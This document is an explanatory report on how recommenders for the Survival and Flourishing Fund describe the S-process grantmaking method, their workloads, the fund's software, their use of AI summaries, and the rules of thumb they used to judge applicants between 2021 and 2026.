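# First-hand accounts by recommenders of the Survival and Flourishing Fund

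## The recommender's job and who has written about it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grantmaking programme for projects that might help humanity and other sentient life survive and do well over the long term. Most of its money goes to work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts about $29 million of that year's $34.33 million under AI and about $2.5 million under biosecurity, with the rest spread across areas such as longevity, forecasting and mathematics. The fund was much smaller at the end of 2019, when the earliest round listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* distributed $2.01 million.

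Nearly all the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. He was the only funder in the main rounds of 2024 and 2025. Other donors have joined him at times, including two in the second half of 2021. The grants listed in the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) add up to $8.86 million from Tallinn and $750,000 from the other two combined. A separate organisation, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), runs the rounds and maintains the software they use.

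Tallinn and the fund assemble a small panel for each round, rather than leaving the choices to a permanent staff of grant officers. The fund calls the panel's members recommenders. For that round only, each recommender reads applications, judges how much good a grant to each applicant would do, and advises how to spend a share of the total.

### From invitation to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses recommenders by invitation, from a list of candidates it draws up with its funders. For 2026 it also asked readers of LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, to suggest names. According to one panel member, in 2021 Tallinn looked for a range of perspectives and a mix of experienced and new recommenders, and left part of the final selection to chance. According to an unsigned comment on *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, an essay about this method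 of grantmaking, three to six members of each panel of six to twelve have served before. This is consistent with the published names, which include Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman in both 2024 and 2025.

The fund's name for what happens next is the S-process, short for "simulation process", because the software shows what grants would result if the funder trusted one recommender more and another less. Mowshowitz, a blogger who publishes as Zvi, has written the fullest descriptions from the inside. Going by Zvi's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) and an outline from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), a round now runs roughly like this:

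1. Organisations apply. A separate group of "speculators" reads the applications first and can approve a quick early grant.
2. Recommenders skim every application that won such a grant, declare conflicts of interest, and choose which applicants to look into.
3. For each applicant they evaluate, recommenders draw a value curve, which states how much good each further dollar would do. (SFF's term is "marginal utility function".)
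4. The recommenders hold three or four meetings of about three hours each. They vote on what to discuss, argue, and redraw their curves until the last meeting ends.
5. The funder decides how much money each recommender gets to direct.
6. The software goes round the panel in turn. Each recommender's next $1,000 goes to whichever applicant offers the most value by that recommender's own curves, given the money already handed out, and this continues until every share runs out.

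In the last step, recommenders take turns allocating $1,000 at a time, with no vote on grants and no pass mark. Suppose one recommender thinks a small theory group is the best applicant and eleven others think it worthless. The group still gets that recommender's first $1,000, and the next, until the curve has fallen far enough for another applicant to look better. If a colleague has already given your favourite enough money, your turn goes to your second choice. Zvi concluded that an applicant mostly needs a champion. For example, the $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, a training programme, in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) came entirely from one group of three of the twelve recommenders.

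The recommendations are advisory. The funder can adjust the final amounts and make grants outside the process. During the second 2023 round, Tallinn gave $1 million on his own initiative to Max Tegmark's group at MIT. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists an S-process recommendation of $223,000 for the same group.

### What changed after 2021

Zvi's first round, in the second half of 2021, had none of four features that later accounts take for granted.

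The early grants in step 1 are speculation grants. They get money to applicants quickly and guarantee them a place in the main round, though in 2024 an applicant needed at least $10,000 in such grants to qualify. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, but a recommender can add an application that hasn't. The fund subtracts the early grant from the amount recommended. If the recommendation is smaller than the early grant, the applicant keeps the early grant and gets nothing more. The fund refills the budgets of the speculators who make these grants according to how highly the recommenders value their picks.

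In 2024 the fund introduced tracks, which are panels within the round that each have their own recommenders and emphasis. The Main Track has six recommenders. The Freedom Track has three and focuses on concentrations of power, and the Fairness Track has three and focuses on ways to "empower the disempowered". Recommenders on any track may fund any eligible application, and in 2025 they funded applications from other tracks so often that the fund called the distinctions less meaningful.

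The same year, the fund added the synthetic mean recommender, a simulated panel member whose value curves average those of all the real ones. It directed $1.69 million in 2024, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and $3.58 million in 2025. Because of it, a recommender's lukewarm opinion of an applicant still influences where a little money goes, even when that recommender would never allocate any to the applicant directly.

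Matching pledges began in 2025. The funder promises to match what a grantee raises from other donors, up to a limit. The grantee picks the rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar. A group with a $100,000 pledge at $2 per outside dollar has to raise $50,000 elsewhere to collect all of it.

The accounts also use two older terms. Recusal means that a recommender withdraws from judging an applicant because of a conflict of interest. In 2021, a recused recommender could answer questions about the applicant but could not fund it. Disendorsement is a recommender's public objection to a grant, which the fund marks with an asterisk in its published table.

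The amount of money one recommender directs varies widely, depending on step 5. Zvi estimated that his decisions alone determined where about $1 million went in 2024. That matches the published totals, in which the three Freedom Track recommenders together directed $3.29 million. A year later, the fund estimated that the Freedom and Fairness tracks would each direct $2–4 million. The Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million each, and the Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million, or $600,000 each. Recommenders don't know how much they will direct while they do the work, because the funder settles the split only at the end.

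### The people who have written about it

Zvi is the main source. He served as a recommender in the second half of 2021, in 2024 and in 2025, and wrote at length about the first two of those rounds. He was something of an outsider on the 2021 panel, a critic of effective altruism (the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good) among colleagues who mostly reasoned in its terms. In 2024 he sat on the Freedom Track and could compare notes with only two other recommenders, so his account covers only part of that round.

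In 2024, Zvi first published an essay on the process and then *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), a guide to the organisations for other donors. He had announced that the guide would be purely positive and would leave out any charity he had nothing helpful to write about, so it does not show which charities he rejected.

The harshest account is *SFF is very suboptimal*, posted in mid-2026, after its author had served on the Main Track but before the funders had decided the grants. A fellow recommender's comment calls the author Zach, probably Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what AI companies do about safety. If so, the critic had also benefited from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch in 2025. That would make the complaints somewhat more credible, because a grantee has, if anything, a reason to keep them private.

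A second connection is that AI Lab Watch receives its money through Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong. Lightcone has since opened its own S-process platform, and the 2026 post ends with the hope that SFF's funders will switch to it if it proves better. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the first round of grants is already decided. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists Tallinn among the initial funders.

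In a reply to the post, another 2026 recommender endorsed all of it, with a small reservation about an example that seemed to concern that recommender's own value curves. Ethan, who runs SFC, also replied and disputed several facts. For example, the post says the applications had confusing AI-generated names, but he answered that the short names had been assigned by hand. Recommenders see only the software's interface, so they can guess wrong about how the rest of the process works.

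Oliver Habryka, who announced Lightcone's platform, had been a recommender in both 2021 rounds, according to the fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) and its successor. His remarks in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* concern the method more than any one round. He argues that recommenders with different worldviews criticise each other's evaluations, whereas the staff of an ordinary foundation share a reputation and so protect it in front of the donor. He has interests on both sides, because Lightcone now competes with SFF but has also regularly received its grants, including $880,000 from the second 2021 round.

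| Author | Round | Date | Kind of text | Main verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zvi | 2021, second half | 2021 | Long essay on process and applicants | More money than good places to put it |
| Zvi | 2024 | 2024 | Essay on what had changed | Many strong applicants, far too little time |
| Zvi | 2024 | 2024 | Guide for donors | Plenty of good charities could use more money |
| Zach (probably Stein-Perlman), *SFF is very suboptimal* | 2026 | Mid-2026 | Critical post | Attractive idea, bad execution |
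| Second 2026 recommender | 2026 | Mid-2026 | Comment under that post | Endorses it |
| Oliver Habryka, in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* | Both 2021 rounds | 2026 | Quoted remarks on the method | Mutual criticism is a key benefit |

The table is probably incomplete. Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd served as recommenders in 2024 and Nathan Labenz in 2025, and all three have large audiences. At least one other recommender has briefly mentioned a round while writing about where to donate.

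### How much the sample can bear

Even so, the sample is tiny. Six people served in the second half of 2021, three of them anonymously. Twelve served in 2024, six anonymously, and twelve in 2025, three anonymously. The detailed accounts in the table cover only two of those 30 places, both held by Zvi. The 2026 main round adds twelve places, one long post and one comment. None of the accounts in the table is by a Fairness Track recommender.

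In 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund told recommenders that they may share their own inputs, both first drafts and final versions, in public or in private. They must hide the identity of colleagues who asked for anonymity and respect the applicants' privacy. They may share their numbers even if this makes it easier to work out someone else's, though the fund asks people not to try to do that deliberately. The same rule stood in 2024 and 2025. Yet neither Zvi's 2024 essay nor *SFF is very suboptimal* includes any value curves. Outsiders can compare the general claims in these accounts with the published grants, but they can't check whether the accounts match what the two recommenders entered into the software. The grant tables don't provide that information either, because since 2024 they have split the money by track and not by person.

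The published accounts are probably biased in both directions by who chooses to write. Recommenders who found the job tolerable have little reason to write 2,000 words about it, but those who hope to be invited back, or whose employers may apply next year, have a reason to keep criticism private. Zvi publishes constantly, so his essays depend less on his having a grievance, and one of his aims in 2021 was to get more organisations to apply. The 2026 author wrote because he had become convinced that the fund was wasting easy opportunities. He predicted that at least three of the other five Main Track recommenders would call their experience negative overall, but he thought most of them were less pessimistic than he was.

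The second 2026 recommender planned a separate write-up, but SFF had suggested holding off on the most worrying point until it settled a policy in September. In a later comment, apparently the same person said they had dropped the write-up because, with Lightcone's platform running, it would have felt unkind to SFF.

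## How recommenders spent their time

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks recommenders for about 30 hours of work per round. Zvi and Zach both spent more. Zach, who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal*, had expected most of his colleagues to go far past 30 hours but wrongly thought he could stop there himself. Zvi, who served for the fourth time in 2026, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he had consistently exceeded the 30 hours, sometimes several times over.

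In the second half of 2021, the panel held four meetings, one of them optional, that each lasted hours. Zvi also spent many hours reading applications, talked one-on-one with other recommenders and met a number of applicants. He thought the panel wasted very little time, although the first meeting could have been shorter. He wrote that doubling his hours would not have been practical, and guessed that the same was true of most of his colleagues.

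That round had less than half as many applications as the 2024 round. Zvi compared the work in 2024 to blitz chess because he had to get through well over 100 applications in the same amount of time. Ethan, the head of SFC, counted about 120 applications in 2025 and about 200 in 2026.

| | 2021, second half | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Less than half the 2024 number | Well over 100 | About 200 |
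| Meetings | Four, one optional | Three or four, of three hours each | Probably as in 2024 |
| Help from AI | None mentioned | Claude | Summaries, suggestions on notes, other tools |
| Zvi on the time available | Real pressure | Not remotely enough | Process breaking down |

Zvi's 2026 verdict comes from a post promoting Lightcone Commons, the competing platform, where he will be a paid evaluator. That gives him a reason to stress SFF's troubles. But he still calls his overall view of SFF positive, and he was complaining about the shortage of time in 2021, before the platform existed.

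### What fits into 30 hours

Zach illustrated the problem with one task, which he admitted was cherry-picked. SFC asked each recommender to spend an hour glancing at the top of 150 to 200 applications and scoring, from 0 to 4, how much they wanted to investigate each one. That allows 18 to 24 seconds per application, about enough to open the page, read a couple of sentences and enter a number. At two minutes each, 200 applications would take six hours and 40 minutes, more than a fifth of the 30 hours.

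Ethan replied that recommenders had to skim every application but only had to form opinions on 50. Not counting meetings, 30 hours comes to 9 minutes for each of 200 applications, or 36 minutes for each of 50. If the 30 hours include meetings, and the 2026 panel met as often as the 2024 panels did, 18 to 21 hours remain for applications. That allows 22 to 25 minutes for each of the 50 if recommenders spend no time skimming the other 150.

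To evaluate an application in those minutes, the recommender has to draw a value curve, write some kind of note and give the applicant some positive or negative feedback. A commenter evidently speaking for SFC described these steps under Oliver Habryka's announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026).

Ethan also pointed out that the required workload was the same as in 2025, apart from about 80 more applications to skim. At 18 seconds each, those take 24 minutes. But recommenders now had to pick their 50 out of 200 instead of 120, and it's hard to pick well among applications you have looked at for 18 seconds.

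Some of the extra hours were voluntary. Zach still thinks he could have made good recommendations in 30 hours if he had been free to organise the work himself. He said he went over because he had to complete at least 50 evaluations and because the funder sets each recommender's budget at the end. That budget depends indirectly on how much time the recommender has put in, so recommenders who want more influence have to work longer. This probably puts people with demanding jobs at a disadvantage, even if they have good judgment.

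Zvi complained that the procedures made recommenders return to every application several times, mostly unproductively, and do many small tasks throughout the round. He also found it odd to limit himself to 30 hours when his choices might direct as much money as he would earn in his lifetime. He directed about $1 million in 2024, or roughly $33,000 for each of the 30 hours.

Habryka, who has been a recommender, expects new evaluators on his platform to need at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 in each quarterly round. His estimate for a newcomer is well above SFF's, even though his evaluators are free to ignore any application. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because his evaluators spend part of the initial time explaining their views to donors.

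### One reading, then emails, then calls

In 2024 Zvi read most applications once. He opened some of the links and documents, decided that the applicant had very little chance of reaching his bar for funding, and entered the best evaluation he could on that basis. He ranked every organisation but put most somewhere in the middle.

Zvi gave a smaller group of applicants more attention. He emailed contacts who might know them and phoned some organisations with questions. Calls lasted 30 to 60 minutes at best, and he rarely spent longer than that on the same applicant outside the calls and group discussions. An hour's call and an hour of checking for each of ten applicants would take a recommender 20 hours, roughly all the time left after meetings. Zvi therefore reserved deeper work for applicants who something had quickly persuaded him might be outstanding.

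He couldn't skip the rest, because everyone's value curves feed into the synthetic mean recommender. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 table, three groups received their entire recommendation from this average and nothing from any of the three tracks: The Future Society ($97,000), Pour Demain ($70,000) and History Lab ($27,000). Some recommenders may have studied these groups closely, but their curves counted no more than those drawn after a single quick reading.

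The 2021 panel worked in a similar way with far fewer applicants. Recommenders investigated only some of them, usually with one person spending not very many hours on each. For the others, they relied heavily on what they already thought of the organisation.

By 2026 even the single reading had become optional in practice. Zach thinks he read no application in full. He and Zvi have different habits, so this doesn't prove that reading declined across the panel, but Zach said his colleagues often worked from AI summaries too. Zvi still felt very short of time and found it impossible to keep 200 applications in his head, even though he had extensive notes and had evaluated many of the applicants in earlier rounds, advantages that a newcomer lacked.

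### What AI did and didn't save

In 2024 Zvi used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and found it only somewhat helpful. By 2026 SFC had built AI into the process. The SFC commenter under Habryka's announcement estimated that it had between five and ten uses that year. One compares a recommender's notes with a checklist of seven features of the most useful past notes, then suggests improvements.

A recent recommender had told Habryka that SFF required a rubric for evaluating applications. The commenter guessed that this rubric was the checklist, which they said was only a nudge, though they could see how someone might have taken it for a rule. Zvi wrote that the tools helped a lot and that improvements during the round had already brought big gains, although many easy gains remained.

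Zach's objection to the summaries is mainly about the length of the applications. He would prefer shorter ones that recommenders actually read. Ethan answered that a shorter, simpler form would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete with the serious ones for attention. One reader of Zach's post, who was used to applications of over 100 pages at the US National Institutes of Health, found SFF's much easier, though with many near-duplicate questions.

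Ethan's argument depends on applicants putting real effort into the form, which was a safer assumption before language models could fill it in. Habryka seems to expect AI-written applications, since his platform gives each one a score from Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, and asks applicants to complete only four sections. With a long form, one model may write the answers and another may condense them for the recommender. The length then no longer filters out many applicants, and the recommender still hasn't read the original.

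### The software, and the organisers' reply

Zach found it hard to navigate within an application and even harder to move between applications. The software kept showing him information he didn't want instead of what he wanted. The buttons for bold text and bullet points didn't work in his browser, and at first he couldn't open applications with special characters in their names. He concluded that SFC had made recommenders use software and procedures it clearly hadn't tested.

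Ethan conceded that SFC doesn't consistently build excellent, bug-free software, which he wrote is hard to do. He mentioned chat channels for reporting bugs and time set aside at the start of meetings for technical problems. He also corrected the claim that SFC apparently doesn't interview its users, but agreed that more interviews would be valuable.

His other corrections vary in how much they settle:

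- **The impossible skim.** Zach wrote that bugs initially made it impossible to finish the one-hour task. Ethan knew of one such bug, which affected three of the roughly 200 applications, and SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it. So the bug was minor. But Ethan didn't defend the one-hour estimate, which was the larger part of the complaint.
- **Lost notes.** Zach wrote that the software usually saved his changes but regularly deleted them. SFC's log of edits showed one note that had gone back to an earlier version and three that had lost part of their text, and Ethan offered to send the missing passages. Four incidents for one user is fewer than "regularly" suggests. It is still a lot for software whose users write their reasons for directing millions of dollars, and a log of this kind may miss text that never reached the server.
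- **Confusing names.** Ethan explained that distinctive short names are hard to find when so many organisations have similar ones. That people and not an AI chose them corrects Zach on who was responsible, but it doesn't answer his complaint that many of the names were wrong or ambiguous, or that the software often hid the ones applicants had chosen.

Earlier, in 2021, Zvi found that his notes on PrivateARPA, one of several applicants hoping to reinvigorate science, had somehow not been saved. He worried that he had then relied too much on his colleagues' impressions and had been wrong not to fund PrivateARPA. He didn't say whether the software was at fault.

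In 2026 Zvi called Zach's specific criticisms valid but reported that the tools were better than before. These views are compatible because Zvi compared the tools with those in three earlier rounds, whereas Zach was new and compared them with what the job needed.

### Who looks at what

Zach complained that each recommender evaluates every application except those they already know don't interest them, and that the panel had poor ways of dividing the work. Ethan replied that recommenders did divide it. The software lets them mark their interest and claim applications for deeper investigation.

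Under the requirements, both could be partly right. If each of the six Main Track recommenders forms an opinion on 50 applications, that makes 300 opinions, or an average of one and a half for each of 200 applications. If the six divided the applications among themselves instead, each would have about 33 and could spend about 54 minutes on each one, before accounting for meetings. But then no applicant would get a second opinion. The S-process depends on comparing how different people value the same applicant, so recommenders review more applications in less depth.

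The Survival and Flourishing Fund might get deeper evaluations in the same amount of time if recommenders could rely on each other's research. They can read each other's notes and ask questions, but the separate tracks made this harder in 2024. On the Freedom Track, Zvi and his two colleagues faced all the applications with little help from the other nine recommenders.

For 2026, SFF added theme rounds on narrower subjects. According to Granted AI, a website that lists grants, each has $2–4 million and its own recommenders with expertise in the area. The main panel still had its 200 applications to review.

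Zach also pointed out that nobody at SFF has the job of following an applicant from one year to the next, and that recommenders don't by default see what professional grantmakers know about that applicant. He wrote that most of his fellow recommenders were new and got little training. A veteran like Zvi remembers some of the applicants' history, but the panel loses that knowledge when he leaves.

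*Lightcone Commons* drops the required meetings and the duty to look at every application. Zvi plans to skip applications outside his core interests when he evaluates there. That should give him more time for the applicants he does consider, but an unusual applicant outside everyone's interests might be overlooked. As Habryka understands SFF's rules, at least one SFF recommender investigates each application.

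### Assistants and pay

In 2021 Zvi proposed hiring people to do the groundwork because recommenders were short of time. These staff would research every organisation before the recommenders started, put the key facts into a consistent form, and later investigate applicants in line for large grants more closely. They would also answer recommenders' questions, summarise papers, check facts, arrange calls, and look for mistakes in recommenders' notes and evaluations. Zvi proposed this even though his own assistants had almost never saved him more time than he put into them. His main worry was that the staff would pull the panel's judgments even further towards whatever the staff were able to assess.

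SFF seems to have adopted parts of this without the staff. Speculators now screen applications, but they don't prepare files for the recommenders. AI summaries and the checklist for notes cover some of the other tasks. Survival and Flourishing Corp's *Job openings* advertised for a software engineer, a product manager and a grants coordinator, to make the software "less cognitively taxing". None of these is a research post, although the coordinator, paid $60,000 to $80,000 a year, might take over some of the scheduling. After the 2026 round, Zvi was still asking for better use of human assistance.

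Whether SFF pays its recommenders is unclear. A reader asked about this under *SFF is very suboptimal* but apparently got no answer. SFF wrote in 2024 that anonymous recommenders had "contributed their time and effort", which sounds like volunteering but would also fit a modest fee. Zvi said in 2021 that someone could pay him enough to free up more time, but that it wouldn't be cheap, so any fee he got was probably small next to his other income. Habryka's list of differences between his platform and SFF, written for former SFF recommenders, doesn't mention pay, which faintly hints that SFF does pay them.

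His own evaluators receive 2% of the money that goes through them, so someone who directed $1 million would earn $20,000. This pay would make it easier to justify spending more than 30 hours, but it also rewards evaluators for winning donors' trust, which isn't quite the same as investigating applicants well.

*Lightcone Commons* also comes closest to Zvi's proposal for assistants. A screening team reads each application as it arrives, gives it several ratings from one to five stars and tags it by subject before the evaluators see it. A reader of the announcement asked whether the staff's own criteria would end up determining where the money went, which was much the same worry Zvi had in 2021.

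## What recommenders looked for in an application

Recommenders couldn't properly investigate well over 100 applications in 30 hours, so they used rules of thumb. In 2021 Zvi described the rules the panel as a whole seemed to use, and in 2024 he described his own. The rules changed a lot, mostly because the panel had more money than good ways to spend it in 2021 and far too little in 2024.

### Eight questions

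In 2021 Zvi thought the panel in effect asked the following about any application whose paperwork was in order:

1. Which cause does this serve, and do I care about it?
2. What exactly do the applicants plan to do, and would it achieve anything?
3. Will they really attempt it, and can we trust them?
4. Can they pull it off? Do they have a track record, and do we know them?
5. Could it backfire?
6. Does anything about them make us uncomfortable?
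7. How much money do they want, and how much could they use?
8. Are there strategic or political reasons to give them more or less?

The first six of these are requirements, and the last two mostly determine the size of the grant. None compares the applicant with other applicants. That made sense for a panel with $9.6 million and a shortage of good options. Zvi believed that any of the six recommenders, given the whole sum to spend alone, would have returned a substantial part of it. The software even included a stand-in applicant called "hold", which saved money for later rounds. A real applicant mostly had to convince one recommender that its project was better than saving the money. A recommender who loved a project would find more money for it, but the amount the applicant could plausibly spend often mattered more than anyone's excitement.

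Some applications failed on the first question, "Do I care?" One group wanted to take children in Flint, Michigan, fly fishing. Zvi was in favor of the idea, but it had nothing to do with the long-term survival of humanity. The question was also harder than it sounds because most of the money was Tallinn's. It seemed to Zvi that the funders wanted recommenders to use their own values and view of the world while also serving the funders' values, and he never found a clean way to do both.

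He turned the questions into advice for applicants, with a warning that he was describing what would win money and not what he wished people would do. The first piece of advice was to apply at all, since applying cost little and the average grant was large. He knew of a group that applied with almost no hope and got nothing, and he still thought it had made a good bet. (He also advised asking for a lot of money, because of how the value curves worked.)

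Much of the rest depended on being legible, meaning that a stranger could quickly see what a project does and fit it into a familiar category. Recommenders raised little objection when a group promised a stack of AI policy papers, because papers were a recognised kind of result. They also accepted promises to gain "influence", which puzzled Zvi because it wasn't clear that the influence would lead to anything. Applicants had to look competent and likely to stick to causes the panel approved of. One vague sentence of doubt from a recommender could seriously hurt an application.

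Recommenders readily supported a cheap project that might not do much good if it seemed very unlikely to do harm, but they were reluctant to support a more ambitious one with a visible risk. Applicants whose past associations made the panel uneasy also fared worse. Zvi accepted that a fund needs some filter against bad actors, but thought this one fell well short of a fair hearing. Another piece of advice was not to get caught lying. One applicant probably got substantially less money because its impact estimate relied on a calculation that a critic had called invalid and that it hadn't fixed. Zvi did his own calculation and found plenty of impact, but still came away with a worse opinion of the group.

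All of this is one critic's reconstruction of how his colleagues thought. He praised them for taking the job seriously, but argued that careful people end up checking for faults when they have too much money to allocate and too little time.

### When the money ran short

By 2024, passing the hurdles was no longer enough for Zvi. He looked for applications that quickly made him think "shut up and take my money", and he knew he would run out of funds before he could support even all of those. Several good organisations wanted more than one recommender's whole budget, and a few asked for a large share of the entire round.

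This seems to have had more to do with what the applications offered and how much they asked for than with the number of applicants. Speculators had already removed the weakest applications, and nearly every group wanted to grow. The number of applicants had more than doubled, but the money had roughly doubled too, from $9.6 million to $19.86 million, so the amount per application can't have fallen very much. Tallinn apparently saw more worth funding as well, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to distribute $5–15 million that year and distributed well over that.

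Zvi had also changed his mind about leaving money for a later round, which he was comfortable doing in 2021. By 2024 he thought that AI as capable as people, or far more capable, might arrive scarily soon, and that governments would decide the main features of AI regulation before long. If so, a dollar spent now does much more good than one spent in a few years, and donors should spend much more aggressively. This accounts for part of the scarcity, because someone who no longer sees much value in holding money will find the same applications more attractive.

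He still backed research that might take many years to become useful, because he wasn't sure how much time was left, but he emphasized it less than in 2021.

### One signal that is hard to fake

Zvi was most confident in a 2024 application when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake. Either someone he trusted was working on the project or vouching for it, or the applicants had done something impressive that he could verify, often personally.

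This is a sensible way to use half an hour, because a former colleague may have watched the applicants work for years and can give an opinion of them in a two-line email. Anyone can write a polished plan, and spending longer reading it mostly teaches a recommender about the plan rather than the applicants.

In the guide for donors that Zvi published after the round, he often relied on the judgment of people he trusted. To check on a British policy group, he asked a trusted source with experience in the UK government. He admitted that he wasn't great at evaluating technical papers directly, so for Timaeus, a group that studies what happens inside AI models, he relied on praise from three researchers he named. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which hopes to find a mathematical basis for ethics, struck him as showing many signs of being "rather bonkers", but several people he trusted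 endorsed it strongly. A stranger with the same proposal would probably have received nothing. The Freedom Track recommended $53,000 for the institute and the other tracks recommended nothing, but speculators had already approved $260,000.

Zvi asked himself whether this favours insiders over outsiders and answered "Oh, hell yes". He tried to correct for it, but knew he probably hadn't corrected enough and had no idea how to fix it within a process like SFF's. He apologised to applicants whose projects he might have backed if he'd had time to look further, and told outsiders to keep applying because the odds still justified the effort.

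In 2021 he had traced the same advantage to three causes. Insiders heard about the fund and knew what it liked. Recommenders knew them, or knew someone who did, which saved hours of checking. Groups with a credible effective altruist label also got the benefit of the doubt, because people assumed they would avoid causing alarm. By his count, groups with explicit effective altruist branding in their application titles received most of the money that round, even though SFF has no formal connection with the movement.

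That count suggests a bias but doesn't show how large it was. Effective altruists had spent years building organisations to work on the risks SFF wants to reduce, so a panel of strangers might also have given them most of the money. To measure the bias, you'd want to know how outsiders with similar projects fared, but neither Zvi nor the fund has published that.

Being too close to a recommender could also hurt an applicant. Zvi couldn't fund Lightcone in 2021 because of a recusal, and he believed this cost the group a decent amount of money, though it still received $880,000.

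The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) confirms that recommenders may invite organisations to apply, which could help outsiders. In 2021 Zvi invited Emergent Ventures India, which gives small grants to promising individuals and had no ties to effective altruism. He also asked the economist Robin Hanson about projects on prediction markets, but none was ready to start. Such invitations widen the pool beyond effective altruism, but they reach only people a recommender has already heard of.

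### Leaving the well-known groups to others

Another of Zvi's 2024 rules was to ask who else would fund an organisation. He raised his rankings for organisations that the rest of the field would find hard to assess, and put less value on large grants to those with a strong story to tell other donors. He still wanted to give those organisations small grants as a public endorsement.

Zvi justified this with an argument about adverse selection, the tendency for the options still available to be worse than those already taken. If a project is both excellent and easy to judge, someone has probably funded it already, so an easy-to-judge project that still needs money may be one that other donors considered and declined. An obscure project may still need money only because other donors have never heard of it.

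Zvi's main example was METR, which tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. He thought its work was great, but so did everyone else, including donors who don't usually fund work on existential risk, and its budget was quickly outgrowing SFF's. His other example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. By 2024 MIRI was mainly campaigning for an international agreement to halt AI progress. Zvi thought its people deserved support for whatever they judged best, but they needed more money than he had to give, and donors could easily understand the cause.

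An outsider can use the published grants to check only roughly whether Zvi followed the rule, because the Freedom column combines his recommendations with those of Nell Watson and an anonymous third recommender.

| Group | Work | Main Track (six people) | Freedom Track (three people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests of advanced AI models | $166,000 | $2,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | Theory of AI alignment | $142,000 | $16,000 |
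| Apollo Research | Tests for deception by AI | $224,000 | $0 |
| Timaeus | Study of AI models' inner workings | $343,000 | $0 |
| FAR AI | Technical safety research | $313,000 | $11,000 |
| MIRI | Policy advocacy, some research | $0 | $54,000 |
| Topos Institute | Mathematics for AI alignment | $0 | $213,000 |
| Eisenstat Research | Mathematics for AI alignment | $0 | $103,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | Mathematical basis for ethics | $0 | $53,000 |

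The five technical groups at the top all appear in Zvi's guide, most of them with his highest confidence rating. They received $1.19 million from the Main Track and $29,000 from the Freedom Track. This split fits Zvi's statement that technical research was a lower priority for his limited funds, partly because other donors could judge it. The three mathematical groups at the bottom have the opposite pattern, which fits the same reasoning.

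Zvi was right that other donors would fund METR. It raised a large sum elsewhere almost at once, and by the time he published his guide he wrote that it needed no money, though it was fundraising again a year later. His expectation is harder to support for MIRI. The $54,000 in the table was the total recommended for it, so neither the nine recommenders on the other tracks nor the synthetic mean recommender directed anything to it. This doesn't refute Zvi, who was counting on donors in general rather than his fellow recommenders, but it is risky to assume that someone else will fund a group that wants to stop the whole industry.

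The rule is also in tension with Zvi's own advice. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) told donors not to insist on being the funder of last resort, because that rewards organisations for putting their best work in danger and punishes those that protect it. If every donor had reasoned about METR as he did, each would have left the large donation to someone else. His small endorsement grants reduce the problem, as does his effort in 2024 to worry less than his colleagues did about SFF's fair share of an organisation's budget. I don't think either removes it, and Zvi didn't say where he would draw the line.

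Zach made the opposite complaint about the 2026 panel. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, he wrote that recommenders gave too little thought to how long an applicant's existing money would last and to what other funders would do, especially Good Ventures, a large foundation that also funds AI safety work. If Good Ventures would have covered a group's whole budget anyway, a grant from SFF mostly saves Good Ventures money. Zach blamed the lack of training and the software, which doesn't bring these facts to recommenders' attention. So asking who else would pay was apparently Zvi's habit and not a standard part of the job.

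### Long shots

A preference for legible projects favours safe ones. In 2021 Zvi compared the panel to academia, where someone with several small, concrete results looks reliable, and someone who has tried two or three enormous projects and failed looks suspect. Yet if a few successes account for most of the good a fund does, the fund should accept many failures to get them.

In 2024 Zvi still called this a huge problem. It was hard to back abstract mathematics on the chance that it might change the world, or a policy campaign that seemed far beyond the abilities of the people running it. Groups had to keep justifying their existence, and a spectacular success brought them little extra money, because a funder stops giving once it considers a group's budget covered. One proposed remedy is to pay people afterwards for big successes, but Zvi saw little enthusiasm for doing this on the scale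 required.

Judging applications by enthusiasm instead of hurdles should have helped long shots, which are more likely to excite one person than to do well on six questions, and to some extent it did. The Freedom Track recommended $369,000 for the three mathematical groups in the table, about 11% of all the money it directed. Zvi thought Topos's work would most likely come to nothing, but that the possible gain still justified the money.

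These long shots came from people Zvi already knew of, though. He had funded Topos in 2021, and he thought well of Sam Eisenstat because of his earlier work. A long shot from an unknown applicant has no record to check and no friend to vouch for it, so it is the application most likely to be rejected after one reading.

### Talent, regranting and salaries

Zvi said his biggest decision about causes in 2024 was to strongly mark down "meta" work and talent pipelines. Meta work helps other projects instead of tackling the problem directly. It includes regranting, where an organisation collects donations and passes them on as smaller grants. Talent pipelines recruit and train new people for the field.

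Zvi thought training more candidates did little good when excellent organisations couldn't pay the people they already wanted to hire. He saw plenty of talent among the applicants but too few ways to use it, except for leaders and managers, who seemed scarce everywhere. He could send money directly to good projects, and saw no reason to expect regranters to choose better. He also assumed that other recommenders would favour both training and regranting.

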